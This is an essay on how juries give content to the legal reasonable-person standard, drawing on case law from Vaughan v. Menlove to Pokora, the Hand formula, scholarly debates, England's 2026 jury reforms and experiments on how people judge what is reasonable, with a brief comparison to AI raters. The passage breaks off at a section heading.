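# Juries and the reasonable-person standard: how lay people give content to legal norms, and how AI raters compare

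## What juries decide and what the reasonable person is

The reasonable person is an imagined careful person whose conduct the law uses as a standard for judging what someone actually did. Courts in England, the United States and other countries with English-derived law use this standard mainly in negligence cases, in which one person sues another for causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Legislators and judges rarely spell out what the reasonable person would do. In the United States, that is often decided by a jury, a group of ordinary citizens who hear a single case. English judges now decide nearly all negligence cases alone, although the classic case on the subject was heard by an English jury.

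### A hayrick in Shropshire

In the summer of 1835 a farmer named Menlove had a hayrick near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that his neighbour Vaughan let to tenants. Badly stacked hay ferments, heats up and can catch fire by itself. According to the report of *Vaughan v. Menlove*, which the Court of Common Pleas decided in January 1837, people warned Menlove about the rick repeatedly over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the rick down he answered that "he would chance it". He made a kind of chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse. The rick burst into flames, and the fire spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

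At the trial Justice Patteson told the jurors to consider whether Menlove had been grossly negligent, and added that Menlove had to show the caution of a prudent man in such circumstances. They found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the only proper question was whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, he should not be liable for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". They also argued that nobody can say what ordinary prudence is, since prudence varies with people's faculties. They cited Patteson himself, who had said in an earlier case about bills of exchange that he never understood what lawyers meant by circumstances that ought to make a prudent man suspicious.

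The court refused the new trial. Chief Justice Tindal answered the complaint about vagueness by saying that the alternative was vaguer, since liability that depended on each person's own judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". He said that judges had long used the prudent man as the test for people who look after borrowed goods, and that juries had always been able to apply it. Justice Park saw no reason to change the verdict except to raise the damages. Justice Vaughan, who shared the plaintiff's surname, thought that Menlove had the insurance in mind.

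Menlove's side had a point about vagueness, and Tindal did not really answer it; he observed that juries coped. A better argument for Tindal's position is that jurors can apply the court's test using what they know of careful people, whereas Menlove's test would require them to find out what he was thinking and how clever he was. The University of Western Ontario's lecture note *Vaughan v. Menlove* lists evidence and ease of administration among the reasons for the court's approach, along with predictability and compensation for victims. It also lists a drawback, which is that a person may be liable for missing a standard he was incapable of meeting.

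Lawyers call such a standard objective because it depends on what a reasonable person would have done or known. A subjective standard would depend on what the defendant actually thought. Courts do adjust the objective standard for some people. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a casebook for law students, includes a 1981 Louisiana case about a blind man who ran a concession stand in a post office. He walked to the toilet without his cane and knocked over a 75-year-old man, who injured his hip. The court compared him with a reasonably prudent blind person, heard evidence that blind people often leave the cane behind in familiar buildings, and found no negligence. Courts also make allowance for a child's age, experience and intelligence, but they make none for low intelligence in an adult like Menlove.

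### Rules and standards

Parliament could have banned hayricks within fifty yards of a neighbour's house. That would have been a rule, which fixes in advance what is required, as a speed limit does. "Reasonable care" is a standard, which leaves whoever decides the case to judge what was required. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts give a standard its content afterwards.

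Each form has its own way of going wrong. A fifty-yard rule would condemn a dry, well-built rick at forty-nine yards and permit a smouldering one at fifty-one. A standard avoids both mistakes, but people learn only from the verdict exactly what it required of them. (After five weeks of warnings, Menlove could hardly plead surprise.)

The history of juries also helps explain why negligence law has a standard at its centre. Kelley and Wendt (2002), in *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence*, draw on the legal historian S.F.C. Milsom for their account. For centuries an English defendant could answer a claim of wrongdoing by pleading "not guilty", and a local jury then decided whether he had done wrong, largely free of control by the judges at Westminster. In the eighteenth century new procedures let the parties bring the facts from the trial back to those judges. Their rulings could, case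 by case, have turned the law of accidents into a mass of small rules, but the reasonable-man standard prevented this. It was so general that judges had to decide only whether a jury could reasonably find that the defendant had fallen short of it. On this reading, the vagueness that Menlove's lawyers complained of kept the decision with the jury.

### Fact, law and the question in between

A court usually convenes a jury for a single case, and the jury decides without professional judges in the room. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, notes that in many countries juries sit only in trials for serious crimes. A jury traditionally has twelve members. The Congressional Research Service's *The Right to a Jury Trial in Civil Cases Part 4* reports that the U.S. Supreme Court accepted six-member civil juries in the federal courts in *Colgrove v. Battin*,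 by five votes to four.

American jurors learn when they arrive that the judge determines the law and "the jury decides the facts", in the words of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Handbook for Trial Jurors*. Reasonableness does not fit this division very well. Whether anyone warned Menlove is a question of fact, and whether a landowner owes his neighbours any care at all is a question of law. But two people can agree on the law and on every event of those five weeks and still disagree about whether Menlove was careless, because they apply the standard to the facts differently.

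American courts generally give that question to the jury as well, and the best-known explanation is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Railroad Company v. Stout* (1873). Henry Stout, aged six, went with two older boys to play on a railway turntable in a small Nebraska settlement. The turntable had no lock, and its latch was broken. While the other boys turned it, the rails caught Henry's foot and crushed it. A jury awarded him $7,500. The company argued that because nobody disputed the facts, negligence was a question of law for the judge to decide.

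Justice Hunt, writing for the court, disagreed. He reasoned that sensible and impartial men could draw different conclusions from the same facts about whether the company had taken proper care, so such cases belong to the jury. Hunt thought the evidence "not strong" and the negligence "slight", but he let the verdict stand because the court's task was not to decide how it would have voted as a juror. He allowed judges to decide extreme cases, such as that of a coachman who deliberately drives within inches of a precipice. Today a judge can do this by directed verdict, a ruling that the evidence allows only one answer.

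Juries usually return a general verdict, which gives only the outcome (guilty or not, liable or not) without reasons. The *Alabama Rules of Civil Procedure* make this the default, though a judge may instead ask for a special verdict, with a written finding on each issue of fact. Even separate questions may not show why the jurors found the defendant careful or careless. In the Judicial Council of California's model verdict form, *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2025), the first question is "Was [name of defendant] negligent?" and the jurors tick yes or no. A jury in Menlove's case could have blamed the place he chose for the rick, the state of the hay or the chimney, and nobody outside the jury room would know which. As Kelley and Wendt point out, the jury then disbands, and the next one may reach the opposite conclusion about almost identical conduct.

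In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that Belgium had violated a convicted man's right to a fair trial because he lacked sufficient safeguards to let him understand why the jury had found him guilty. But the court did not require jurors to give reasons, the Law Gazette reported. One of the judges, Judge Jebens, wrote in an opinion available on Lexploria that requiring reasons would undermine the very existence of the jury system. Before the ruling, Belgium had already changed its law to make trial courts state the main reasons for a conviction.

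### What the judge tells the jurors

A verdict doesn't explain what the standard requires, and the judge's instructions leave that for the jury to decide. California's basic negligence instruction, which the law firm Nakase Wade reproduces in *401. Basic Standard of Care* (2003) with the revisions of May 2020, is typical and takes under a minute to read aloud. It defines negligence, which can be an act or an omission, as a "failure to use reasonable care" to prevent harm to oneself or others. A person is negligent if they do something "a reasonably careful person would not do" or fail to do something such a person would have done in the same situation. The instruction ends with the sentence "You must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the situation of the party concerned.

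The definition explains reasonable care by reference to a reasonably careful person, and leaves jurors to decide what that person would do. Menlove's jury would have found nothing in it about how far a rick should stand from a cottage, or how many warnings are too many to ignore. The notes to a companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence*, quote a court's explanation that in most cases judges have set no standard more precise than the reasonably prudent person, because each case presents different conditions. In the 1880s, a Georgia court gave a bolder reason in *Richmond & Danville Railroad v. Howard*, holding that a judge cannot instruct jurors on what a prudent man would do because, in the eyes of the law, "the jury know it better than the court".

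Some instructions offer more help. The Massachusetts Superior Court's model instruction, *General Negligence and Causation* (2025), suggests that jurors consider how likely an injury was, how serious it might have been, how obvious the risk should have been to the defendant, and how much it would have cost to avoid. It assigns no weights to these factors, and the next sentence is "Then you make a judgment." The drafters also dropped the traditional word "prudent" because they thought some jurors might find it "peculiar, unhelpful or distracting".

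Small differences in wording can matter in jury instructions. Kelley and Wendt collected the pattern instructions of 48 American states and found that a few refer to an "ordinarily careful" person, while most have something like an "ordinary, careful" one. An ordinary, careful person is always careful, but "ordinarily careful" means careful most of the time, so the phrase encourages jurors to forgive the kind of lapse everybody commits now and then. Courts have consistently held this to be an error.

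Scholars do not agree on what the question to the jury means in the first place. Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, describes a debate that has run for decades without producing an accepted definition. Kelley and Wendt count five answers:

- Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, thought that jurors report whether experience would have warned an ordinary person of the danger. Once judges have learned the answer, they should turn it into a rule and dispense with the jury.
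- Economically minded scholars read the question as the Hand formula, which requires a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of harm times the size of the harm.
- Others hold that jurors apply the moral values that prevail in their community.
- Heidi Li Feldman, a legal scholar, describes a thought experiment in which jurors put a person with the virtues of prudence and carefulness in the defendant's place and imagine what that person would do.
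- On the last view, jurors report whether the defendant broke a safety convention that the community had adopted.

The reason for asking a jury depends on which of these views one takes. If jurors report a convention or an experience of danger, they are witnesses of a sort to how people live, and they can be mistaken. If they express the community's morals, it is harder to say what a mistake would be. The jury's role is hardest to explain under the Hand formula, since a judge can do the same calculation. The formula's defenders could reply that weighing safety against cost is a job for a legislature, and that a jury is a small representative body. The jury instructions give the formula little support. Among the states whose instructions referred to unreasonable, foreseeable risk, only Louisiana gave jurors a test that weighed costs against benefits, and its judges could leave it out.

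In the two 1970s experiments in *Juridic decisions in ignorance of the law or in light of it*, people given Michigan's negligence instructions understood the law about as well as people given no instructions. Diamond, Murphy and Rose (2012), in *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations*, studied the deliberations of fifty real civil juries and rejected the common belief that jurors either ignore the law or get hopelessly lost in it. Jurors probably have little to misunderstand about reasonable care itself, since the instruction mostly leaves the question to them.

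### Why ask lay people at all

The oldest argument for juries is that jurors know things a judge does not. Justice Hunt pictured the merchant, the mechanic, the farmer and the laborer pooling their experience, and wrote that a dozen men "know more of the common affairs of life" than one. Hardly any American court then let women serve. Hans, Diamond and colleagues, in *Judgment by Peers*, write that lay people bring community values into legal decisions and can make the courts more transparent and legitimate. Lay people are also a check on officials, since a corrupt or out-of-touch judge can do less damage when others decide the verdict. These reasons can conflict, because a representative jury might know nothing about turntables or hayricks, and choosing jurors who do might make the jury less representative.

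In most countries that involve lay people, lay judges decide cases together with professional judges in mixed courts. Machura, Kutnjak Ivković and Hans (2023), in *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union*, note that countries use lay judges even more often than juries, in civil as well as criminal courts. Kutnjak Ivković, Diamond and colleagues (2021), in *A Worldwide Perspective on Lay Participation*, surveyed 195 countries and found that almost two-thirds rely on lay people in some form in criminal cases. Traditional juries are much rarer. At the time of *Taxquet*, only 10 of the 47 countries in the European Convention on Human Rights had them.

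Companies that build AI systems also put loosely worded questions to lay people. They recruit raters to judge a system's outputs and use the judgments in training. They may ask a rater which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful. Like jurors, raters have to decide much of what such words mean case by case.

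## How judges and juries divide the work of setting the standard of care

In an American negligence case, the judge decides whether the jury will determine what reasonable care required, and can sometimes set aside the jury's answer. The jury's control over the standard therefore depends on when judges step in, which judges have argued about since the nineteenth century.

### From duty to review

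Suppose a shopper slips on spilled milk in a supermarket, breaks her wrist and sues. The judge first decides whether the shop owed her a duty of care. It did, because shops owe reasonable care to their customers. But judges sometimes rule that a whole class of people owes no duty. For example, a bystander who sees a stranger drowning, and who did nothing to put him in danger, generally has no legal duty to help, however easy the rescue would be. Such a ruling also settles later cases of the same type, so no jury decides what a reasonable bystander would have done.

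The next question is whether the shop fell short of reasonable care, which lawyers call breach. American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, practising lawyers and scholars. Section 8(b) keeps the test from the Nebraska turntable case, under which the jury decides breach when reasonable minds can differ about it. A judge can decide the case if the milk had been on the floor for thirty seconds, because no sensible person would blame the shop, or if staff had walked around it for three hours, because hardly anyone would excuse them. But a spill left for twenty minutes on a busy Saturday goes to the jury.

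The judge's own opinion of the shop isn't supposed to matter. She has no survey to consult, so she has to imagine how far other people could reasonably disagree about it.

The judge may face this question several times. Before trial, the shop can ask her to end the case on the written evidence. At trial, once the shopper has presented her side, the shop can ask for a directed verdict, which the federal courts have called "judgment as a matter of law" since 1991. If the judge refuses, she instructs the jurors and they return a verdict. The losing side can then ask the judge to enter judgment in its favor, arguing that no reasonable jury could have reached that verdict. She can also order a new trial if the verdict goes against the clear weight of the evidence. A new trial is easier to justify, but it only sends the case to another jury.

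Appeal judges review breach with similar restraint, and the Seventh Amendment to the U.S. Constitution limits how far federal courts may re-examine facts that a civil jury has found. (In criminal cases the restraint is stronger still, since a jury's acquittal is final.)

### Holmes and the railway crossing

In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that juries should play a smaller part in setting the standard of care over time. He reasoned that because the law holds everyone to the same external standard of conduct and expects them to know it, someone should be able to state that standard, and stating the law is the courts' job. Judges who are unsure what prudence requires can ask a jury, whose members have practical experience. But if the same situation keeps recurring, Holmes thought the court should settle the standard itself. If the verdicts agree, the court should announce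 the standard they reflect as a rule. If juries keep "oscillating to and fro", the court has to make up its own mind. He also believed that a judge with long experience of trials could represent the community's common sense better than an average jury.

This is attractive if one wants like cases treated alike, but a judge would find it hard to do. Juries give no reasons for general verdicts, so after ten verdicts for injured shoppers, the judge would still have to guess whether the milk, the lighting or the rude manager decided them. The cases are also a skewed sample. Parties tend to settle when they can predict the outcome, so the disputes that reach trial are often close. Verdicts might therefore go back and forth even if the public agreed about nearly all conduct.

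Holmes wrote such a rule himself for the US Supreme Court in *Baltimore & Ohio R. Co. v. Goodman* (1927). Nathan Goodman had died when a train hit his truck at a level crossing, and his widow sued the railway. A building blocked most of his view of the line. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour, and the train was doing at least sixty. The railway argued that Goodman had been careless himself. At the time, such contributory negligence usually defeated the whole claim, however careless the railway had been.

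The jury found for the widow, but Holmes reversed the judgment. He held that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle. He conceded that courts usually leave the question of due care to the jury, but thought that where the standard is clear, judges should lay it down once and for all.

By Holmes's own argument of 1881, the requirement that drivers get out and look was a poor candidate for a fixed rule. He derived it from the danger of the crossing and cited no run of verdicts from which the court had learned that prudent drivers do this. The one jury that had considered Goodman's conduct had found for his widow.

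The rule lasted less than seven years in that form. John Pokora was driving his truck over a crossing in Springfield, Illinois, where parked boxcars hid the main track. He stopped, looked and listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on into the path of a passenger train. The trial judge, following *Goodman*, directed a verdict for the railway. Justice Cardozo's opinion for the Court in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co* (1934) sent the case back for a jury to decide.

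Cardozo objected on practical grounds that drivers hardly ever get out to inspect a crossing, and that doing so may be useless or even dangerous. By the time Pokora had walked forward, looked up the line, climbed back into his seat and started moving, a train that had been out of sight could have reached the crossing.

Cardozo concluded from this that any such rule must take its standard of prudent conduct from the facts of life, and that breaking it must be negligence so obvious that "rational and candid minds could not deem it otherwise". That is very close to the test for a directed verdict. If judges may announce a rule only where all reasonable people would agree, the rule saves some time in later trials but removes no question that the jury would otherwise have decided.

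The *Restatement (Third)* sides with Cardozo. It says that tort law has accepted an "ethics of particularism", in which moral judgments depend on the circumstances of each situation, and that this highlights the role "necessarily fulfilled by the jury". Solomon (2014), in *Juries, Social Norms, and Civil Justice*, thinks this reads too much into one episode. *Pokora* may show only that Holmes picked a bad rule, or that judges had grown unhappy with contributory negligence, which left injured people with nothing if they were partly at fault. American courts make rules about reasonableness in other areas, such as police searches and antitrust. Solomon also asks whether judges could make individual judgments themselves, even if every case needs one.

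England's experience suggests that judges could apply the reasonable person standard themselves, since the standard survived there when judges took over from juries. So the vagueness of reasonable care doesn't by itself explain why lay people should apply it.

### Custom and the Hand formula

Cardozo's point that drivers rarely get out to look raises the question of how much common practice should count. The leading American case on this question is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed the weather warnings. Most of the trade also went without radios, and only one company routinely supplied them.

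Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, held the tugs' owner responsible anyway. He reasoned that common practice is often prudent, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A jury may therefore hear what others in the business do and give it weight. Evidence that most firms take a precaution suggests that it is affordable and that the defendant could have known about it. If no firm takes it, the precaution may not be worth the trouble, or the whole trade may have neglected it. The main exception is medical malpractice, where American courts have traditionally treated the profession's customary practice as the standard itself.

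Hand gave the other side of the comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). The barge *Anna C*, carrying flour, broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944 and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her below the waterline. The man in charge of her had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard he could have called for help, and nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat. To decide whether his absence was negligent, Hand set out the formula that now bears his name, with P for the probability that the barge would break away, L for the gravity of the injury and B for the burden of precautions. The owner is at fault if

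B < P × L.

Hand did not assign a number to any of them. He observed that wartime traffic crowded the harbour and that barges were constantly being moved, and he concluded that it was fair to expect someone aboard during working hours.

Menlove's hayrick from the 1830s can illustrate the arithmetic, with invented figures. If the two cottages were worth £400 and the rick, left alone, had a 5 per cent chance of burning them down, the expected loss would be 0.05 × £400, or £20. Menlove could restack the rick dry, and he could also pay a watchman to sit beside it at night.

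| What Menlove does | Cost of this step | Chance of fire | Expected loss | Loss this step avoids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | £0 | 5% | £20 | £0 |
| Restacks the rick | £6 | 1% | £4 | £16 |
| Restacks it and adds a watchman | £7 | 0.25% | £1 | £3 |

Restacking costs £6 and saves £16, so the formula requires it. The watchman costs £7 and saves only another £3, so Menlove may do without him. Each added precaution has to be judged by its own cost and the further savings it brings. Both precautions together cost £13 and save £19, so comparing only the totals would wrongly suggest that Menlove had to hire the watchman.

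The result also depends heavily on the initial estimate of the risk. If the rick had had a 1 per cent chance of burning the cottages before any precaution was taken, the expected loss would have been £4, and even a perfect precaution would not have been worth £6. Nobody at the time knew whether the true figure was 1 per cent or 5 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the tenants, who might have been asleep inside. To include them, a jury would have to put a price on their lives.

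Both of Hand's cases were admiralty cases, which American judges try without juries. He was explaining his own decisions, as judges must, rather than writing instructions for jurors. American judges seldom give jurors the formula, but a lawyer can still introduce its reasoning by pointing out that a two-dollar latch would have prevented the accident. Experiments can test whether jurors weigh costs this way when nobody tells them to.

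### Where the content comes from

Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law and later a federal judge, argued in *A Theory of Negligence* (1972) that the formula describes how negligence law works even when nobody mentions it. He read about 1,500 American appeal decisions from 1875 to 1905 and concluded that the law broadly encouraged people to take precautions that were worth their cost. But judges made those decisions, so they are weaker evidence about juries. Stephen Gilles, a legal scholar, has tried to connect the formula to the jury's role. On his account, the reasonable person balances risks against burdens, and jurors supply the values used in the balancing. A jury could then put a value on a night's peace of mind for Menlove's neighbours, which has no market price.

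Others think this gets the order wrong. Hetcher (2004), in *Juror Norms and the Reasonable Person Standard*, complains that the economic account marginalises the jury, as does its main rival, corrective justice, on which tort law makes wrongdoers repair the wrongs they have done to particular people. Both accounts start from what reasonable care ought to mean and treat jurors as merely applying it. Hetcher argues that, in practice, the norms jurors bring with them fill out the standard. Catharine Wells had earlier defended the jury on the ground that its setting produces "locally objective" judgments, which are more than one juror's taste but aren't meant to hold everywhere. Cristina Tilley also places the community at the centre of tort law, and sees trials as occasions for its members to restate and revise what they expect of one another.

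Hetcher's claim is persuasive as a description of a single trial. The judge's instruction leaves the standard open, so whatever the jurors based their decision on is the standard's content in that case. But another jury might base its decision on something else.

In *Folk Tort Law*, Geistfeld (2020) argues that jurors must share a metanorm, a norm for evaluating more specific norms, if lay people's understanding is to make reasonable care determinate enough to work as law. He proposes reciprocity as that metanorm. People who keep to a mutual practice are willing to punish those who take its benefits and ignore its burdens. For example, a driver who signals before turning expects others to do the same and resents someone who swerves across without warning. As a juror, she can bring that resentment to a case about an unfamiliar kind of accident. Geistfeld cites substantial evidence that reciprocity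 guides behaviour in general, but says only that it "quite plausibly" guides jurors. He treats the question of why the law should enforce such a norm as separate.

His argument assumes that the standard must be determinate. In *The Trouble with Negligence* (2001), Kenneth Abraham denied that it always is. In what he called bounded cases, the jury can apply an independent norm, such as a safety regulation or an established practice. In unbounded cases no such norm exists, and the jury has to create one while appearing to apply it. Milk left on a shop floor for twenty minutes may well be an unbounded case, since a community can agree that shops should mop their floors without having settled how quickly.

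Abraham's view fits legal procedure fairly well. Where people share a clear norm, reasonable minds won't differ and the judge can direct a verdict. The jury decides the cases where reasonable people could disagree, and in those it is least likely to find an existing norm. It can still apply a shared way of thinking about new situations, which is all that Geistfeld's theory requires.

### Are jurors good reporters of social norms?

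Solomon mainly challenges the idea that jurors are experts in social norms. He disputes four assumptions behind it: that lay people are good at identifying norms, especially the kind at issue in negligence; that weighing all the circumstances gives better results than looking at a few fixed factors; that it helps to see only one case; and that many people with varied experience make a wise crowd. A juror who has shopped all her life knows how people behave in shops, but she may have no idea how often a careful manager inspects the floor, let alone how a careful drug company tests a compound.

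He also thinks that judges have three advantages that have little to do with legal training. They must give reasons, they see many similar cases, and they must treat like cases alike. The judge and legal writer Jerome Frank had criticized juries more harshly in 1949, when he called jury-made law "capricious and arbitrary". In 1976 James Henderson, a tort scholar, warned that deciding liability case by case on all the circumstances would turn negligence into a "thinly disguised lottery".

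Solomon's remedy lies between Holmes's position and Cardozo's. Courts would adopt presumptive rules based on outside evidence of what people accept, such as statutes and regulations, custom, and the markets for goods and for liability insurance. A supermarket that followed a sound industry practice for inspecting floors would then be presumed to have taken reasonable care. But an industry may write the practice to suit itself, which is the worry Hand raised about the tugs. The injured person could rebut the presumption, which partly answers this worry if courts let her do so fairly often.

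Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who defend the jury, reply that Solomon misdescribes its job. They argue that there may be no correct answer for jurors to report. In their view, citizens have to decide what they may reasonably demand of one another, and it is fair to let a randomly chosen group of them do it. On this view, a juror who misjudges what most shops do has made a mistake about evidence but hasn't failed as a decision-maker. Solomon responds, drawing on his earlier work, that people overstate the jury's virtues as a political institution. Fair selection also doesn't help a shop know in advance how often to mop.

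Others dispute that the standard is unpredictable. Posner has written that a standard that captures lay intuitions can give more legal certainty than a network of precise but technical rules, because people already know roughly what it demands. Solomon grants much of this. He assumes that social norms guide everyday conduct well enough, and instead criticizes the discretion that open-ended standards give to whoever decides the case.

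Solomon accepts that the jury's defenders have largely won the argument about competence by showing that judges and juries agree in most cases. This agreement makes it hard to believe that verdicts are random. It also weakens the claim that jurors have special access to norms, because if they did, we would expect them to disagree with judges more often.

### What verdicts do outside the courtroom

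A jury's verdict binds only the parties. The next jury isn't told about it, and lawyers can't cite it as precedent on what reasonable care requires. Few disputes reach a verdict. Marc Galanter found in *The Vanishing Trial* (2004) that the share of federal civil cases ending in a trial of any kind fell from 11.5 per cent in 1962 to 1.8 per cent in 2002, and jury trials have remained rare since.

Juries still influence the rest, because the parties bargain over what a jury would probably do. Suppose both sides give the shopper a 60 per cent chance of winning $100,000, and a trial would cost each of them $15,000. The shopper's expected gain from a trial is $60,000 less her costs, so she does better by accepting any offer above $45,000. The shop's expected loss is $60,000 plus its own costs, so it does better by settling for anything below $75,000. They will probably settle between those two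 amounts without a jury hearing the case.

Insurance companies do much of this imagining. In *Settled Out of Court* (1970), the sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that adjusters handling road-accident claims made little use of the reasonable-person standard. They relied on simple presumptions drawn largely from traffic rules, such as that the driver who runs into the car in front is at fault. So something like Holmes's hardening of standards into rules took place in claims offices, where no judge announced the rules and no appeal court reviewed them. Insurers can pass these rules on to the public through premiums and the precautions they require of the businesses they cover.

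News reports spread verdicts more widely but less accurately. In 1994 a New Mexico jury awarded $2.7 million in punitive damages to Stella Liebeck, a 79-year-old woman badly burned by McDonald's coffee. The judge cut the sum to $480,000 and the parties settled privately, but the jury's figure became famous. A business owner who learns about juries from such stories will overestimate what they usually award, and may take precautions that no ordinary jury would demand.

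### England's plans to restrict jury trial

England's recent dispute over juries is about criminal trials, and it began with a backlog of cases. The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026) reported that nearly 81,000 cases were waiting in the Crown Court, where juries sit, in June 2026. The government had asked Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, to review the criminal courts. According to the law reform charity JUSTICE, he recommended that a judge and two magistrates, without a jury, try cases with a likely sentence of three years or less.

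The Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), introduced on 25 February, went further and gave those cases to a judge alone, in a new Bench Division of the Crown Court. It also provided for judge-alone trials in long and technical fraud cases, and it removed the right to elect in "either-way" cases, which either magistrates or the Crown Court can try. That right lets defendants choose the Crown Court even when magistrates are willing to keep the case, as the Criminal Bar Association's *The Nutshell Guide to the Courts and Tribunals Bill 2026* (2026) explains. In April the Green MP Siân Berry told the committee examining the bill that, by the government's own impact assessment, jury trials would fall by half (Parallel Parliament, *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026).

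On 4 October the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) announced that the government would drop the Bench Division, the most contested part of its reforms. Berry's figure may no longer hold because it predates that decision. The ministry kept the judge-alone fraud trials, longer sentencing powers for magistrates and the end of the right to elect. The bill passed its last Commons stage on 13 October, and the UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) page shows the Lords debating it at report stage on 1 December. It was not yet law in early December.

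The surviving plans would still move decisions away from juries. The central question in a fraud trial is often whether the defendant was dishonest by the standards of ordinary people, and in the longest cases a judge would now decide that. Cases that stay with the magistrates are different, because most magistrates are themselves lay volunteers. Unlike jurors, they sit repeatedly, hear similar cases and explain their decisions, so they have some of the advantages that Solomon sees in judges. They are also in short supply. Scottish Legal News' *Westminster's Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials* reports that the number of magistrates was about 15,000 in 2025, and that MPs on the committee called the target of 21,000 by 2029 "unrealistic". The government replied that it was on track, with 655 appointments between April and June 2026, up from 384 in the same months of 2025.

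## How lay people decide whether conduct was reasonable

American judges tell jurors to imagine what a reasonably careful person would have done, but say little about how to do it. To study how people decide, researchers have given them short cases and changed one detail at a time. Most of the recent experiments test four theories of what people mean by "reasonable".

Suppose, in the spilled milk example, that most supermarkets clear a spill within twenty minutes, shoppers think five minutes would be ideal, and this shop took twelve. The shop was careful if "reasonable" means average, but careless if it means ideal. If it means cost-justified, the answer comes from the Hand formula, and what other shops do is irrelevant. On the fourth theory, people mix the usual with the ideal and draw the line somewhere between five and twenty minutes, so the case is close.

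The two simplest standards for reasonable conduct are what people do on average and what they would ideally do, and legal theorists have well-known objections to both. They argue that an average standard excuses any carelessness most people share, including accidents most drivers would have caused, and that an ideal standard condemns nearly everyone.

### Between the average and the ideal

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, borrowed a method that Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe had used to study what people call "normal". He recruited 217 people online and asked them about thirteen quantities that could matter in a legal dispute. One group estimated the average for each quantity, a second the ideal and a third the reasonable amount. A fourth group estimated the reasonable amount after reading a text that asked them to imagine being on a jury.

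One item was the number of weeks that a person charged with a crime waits for trial. People put the average at 17.1 weeks and the ideal at 6.9. The imagined jurors thought that 9.6 weeks was reasonable, which is much shorter than what people believed to be usual but still longer than they would have liked. These are the mean answers that Tobia reports for that item and five others:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Legally reasonable |
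| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Loud events a year at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood | 29.9 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
| Interest rate on a loan (per cent) | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 30.9 |
| Weeks to return an online purchase | 3.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Hours to think over a risky business offer | 17.8 | 32.3 | 33.3 |

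The imagined jurors' answer fell between the average and the ideal for eleven of the thirteen quantities. The exceptions were the business offer and the chance that a company found liable for pollution will pollute again. For the latter, the "reasonable" figure of 58 per cent was higher than the average of 54, perhaps because people thought they were being asked for a sensible prediction.

Where the reasonable amount falls between the average and the ideal varies widely. The reasonable number of loud events is 86 per cent of the way from the average to the ideal, while the reasonable notice from a landlord is only 39 per cent of the way. Someone who knew what people consider the average and ideal times for mopping floors could therefore guess the range for a reasonable time, but not the time itself.

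Tobia also used the ideal and average estimates together to predict the imagined jurors' answers across the thirteen items. The ideal was the stronger predictor, with a weight of 0.65 compared with 0.36 for the average. In the group that had not read the text about juries, the average added too little to reach his threshold for statistical significance.

Another difficulty is that Tobia compared group means, and different people supplied each of the three figures. If some participants took "reasonable" to mean average and the rest took it to mean ideal, the mean could fall between the two even though no individual had blended them. The difference would matter in a jury room, because twelve people who each blend the two might agree on about ten weeks fairly easily, while jurors split between seven weeks and seventeen would have a disagreement to resolve.

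Tobia's other experiments used twenty everyday quantities, and some of the answers are odd. People imagining themselves on a jury gave $247 as the mean legally reasonable amount to cheat on one's taxes, a figure no tax authority would accept. It fell between the figures for the average amount ($605) and the ideal amount ($136). They seem to have understood "reasonable" as something like "tolerable", which makes little sense for tax fraud but may be close to how a juror judges the condition of a shop's floor.

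In *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025), Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues put all thirty-three questions to 2,351 people in Brazil, Colombia, Germany, India, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United States. They wanted to know whether "reasonable" has a common core across languages or is just a vague word that is useful to lawyers. This time they compared medians. In nine of the countries, the legally reasonable figure lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, for at least 85 per cent of the questions. A small group of Polish legal experts also reached 85 per cent. In India the share was 30 per cent, about what would be expected by chance.

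Ties make some of this support look stronger than it is. In the American sample, for example, the median notice for a landlord was 24 hours for the average, the ideal and the reasonable amount. This tie counted as a success for the theory, although it can't show how people combine the average with the ideal. When the researchers stopped counting ties in the theory's favour, the share of successes fell to 48.5 per cent in Lithuania and to zero in India. It stayed above half in the other eight countries.

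The Indian data look unreliable. The median answer for the ideal percentage of schoolchildren who are bullied was higher than the median answer for the average percentage, which suggests that many participants misread the questions or that the translation was misleading. Still, dismissing the one clear failure is risky, especially since seven of the other nine countries were in Europe or North America. The samples were also uneven. The Lithuanian participants, whom the researchers recruited by word of mouth, had a mean age under twenty.

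A shared pattern doesn't mean shared answers either. Italians thought that twenty loud events a year were reasonable, and Poles thought six.

### What other people do and what care costs

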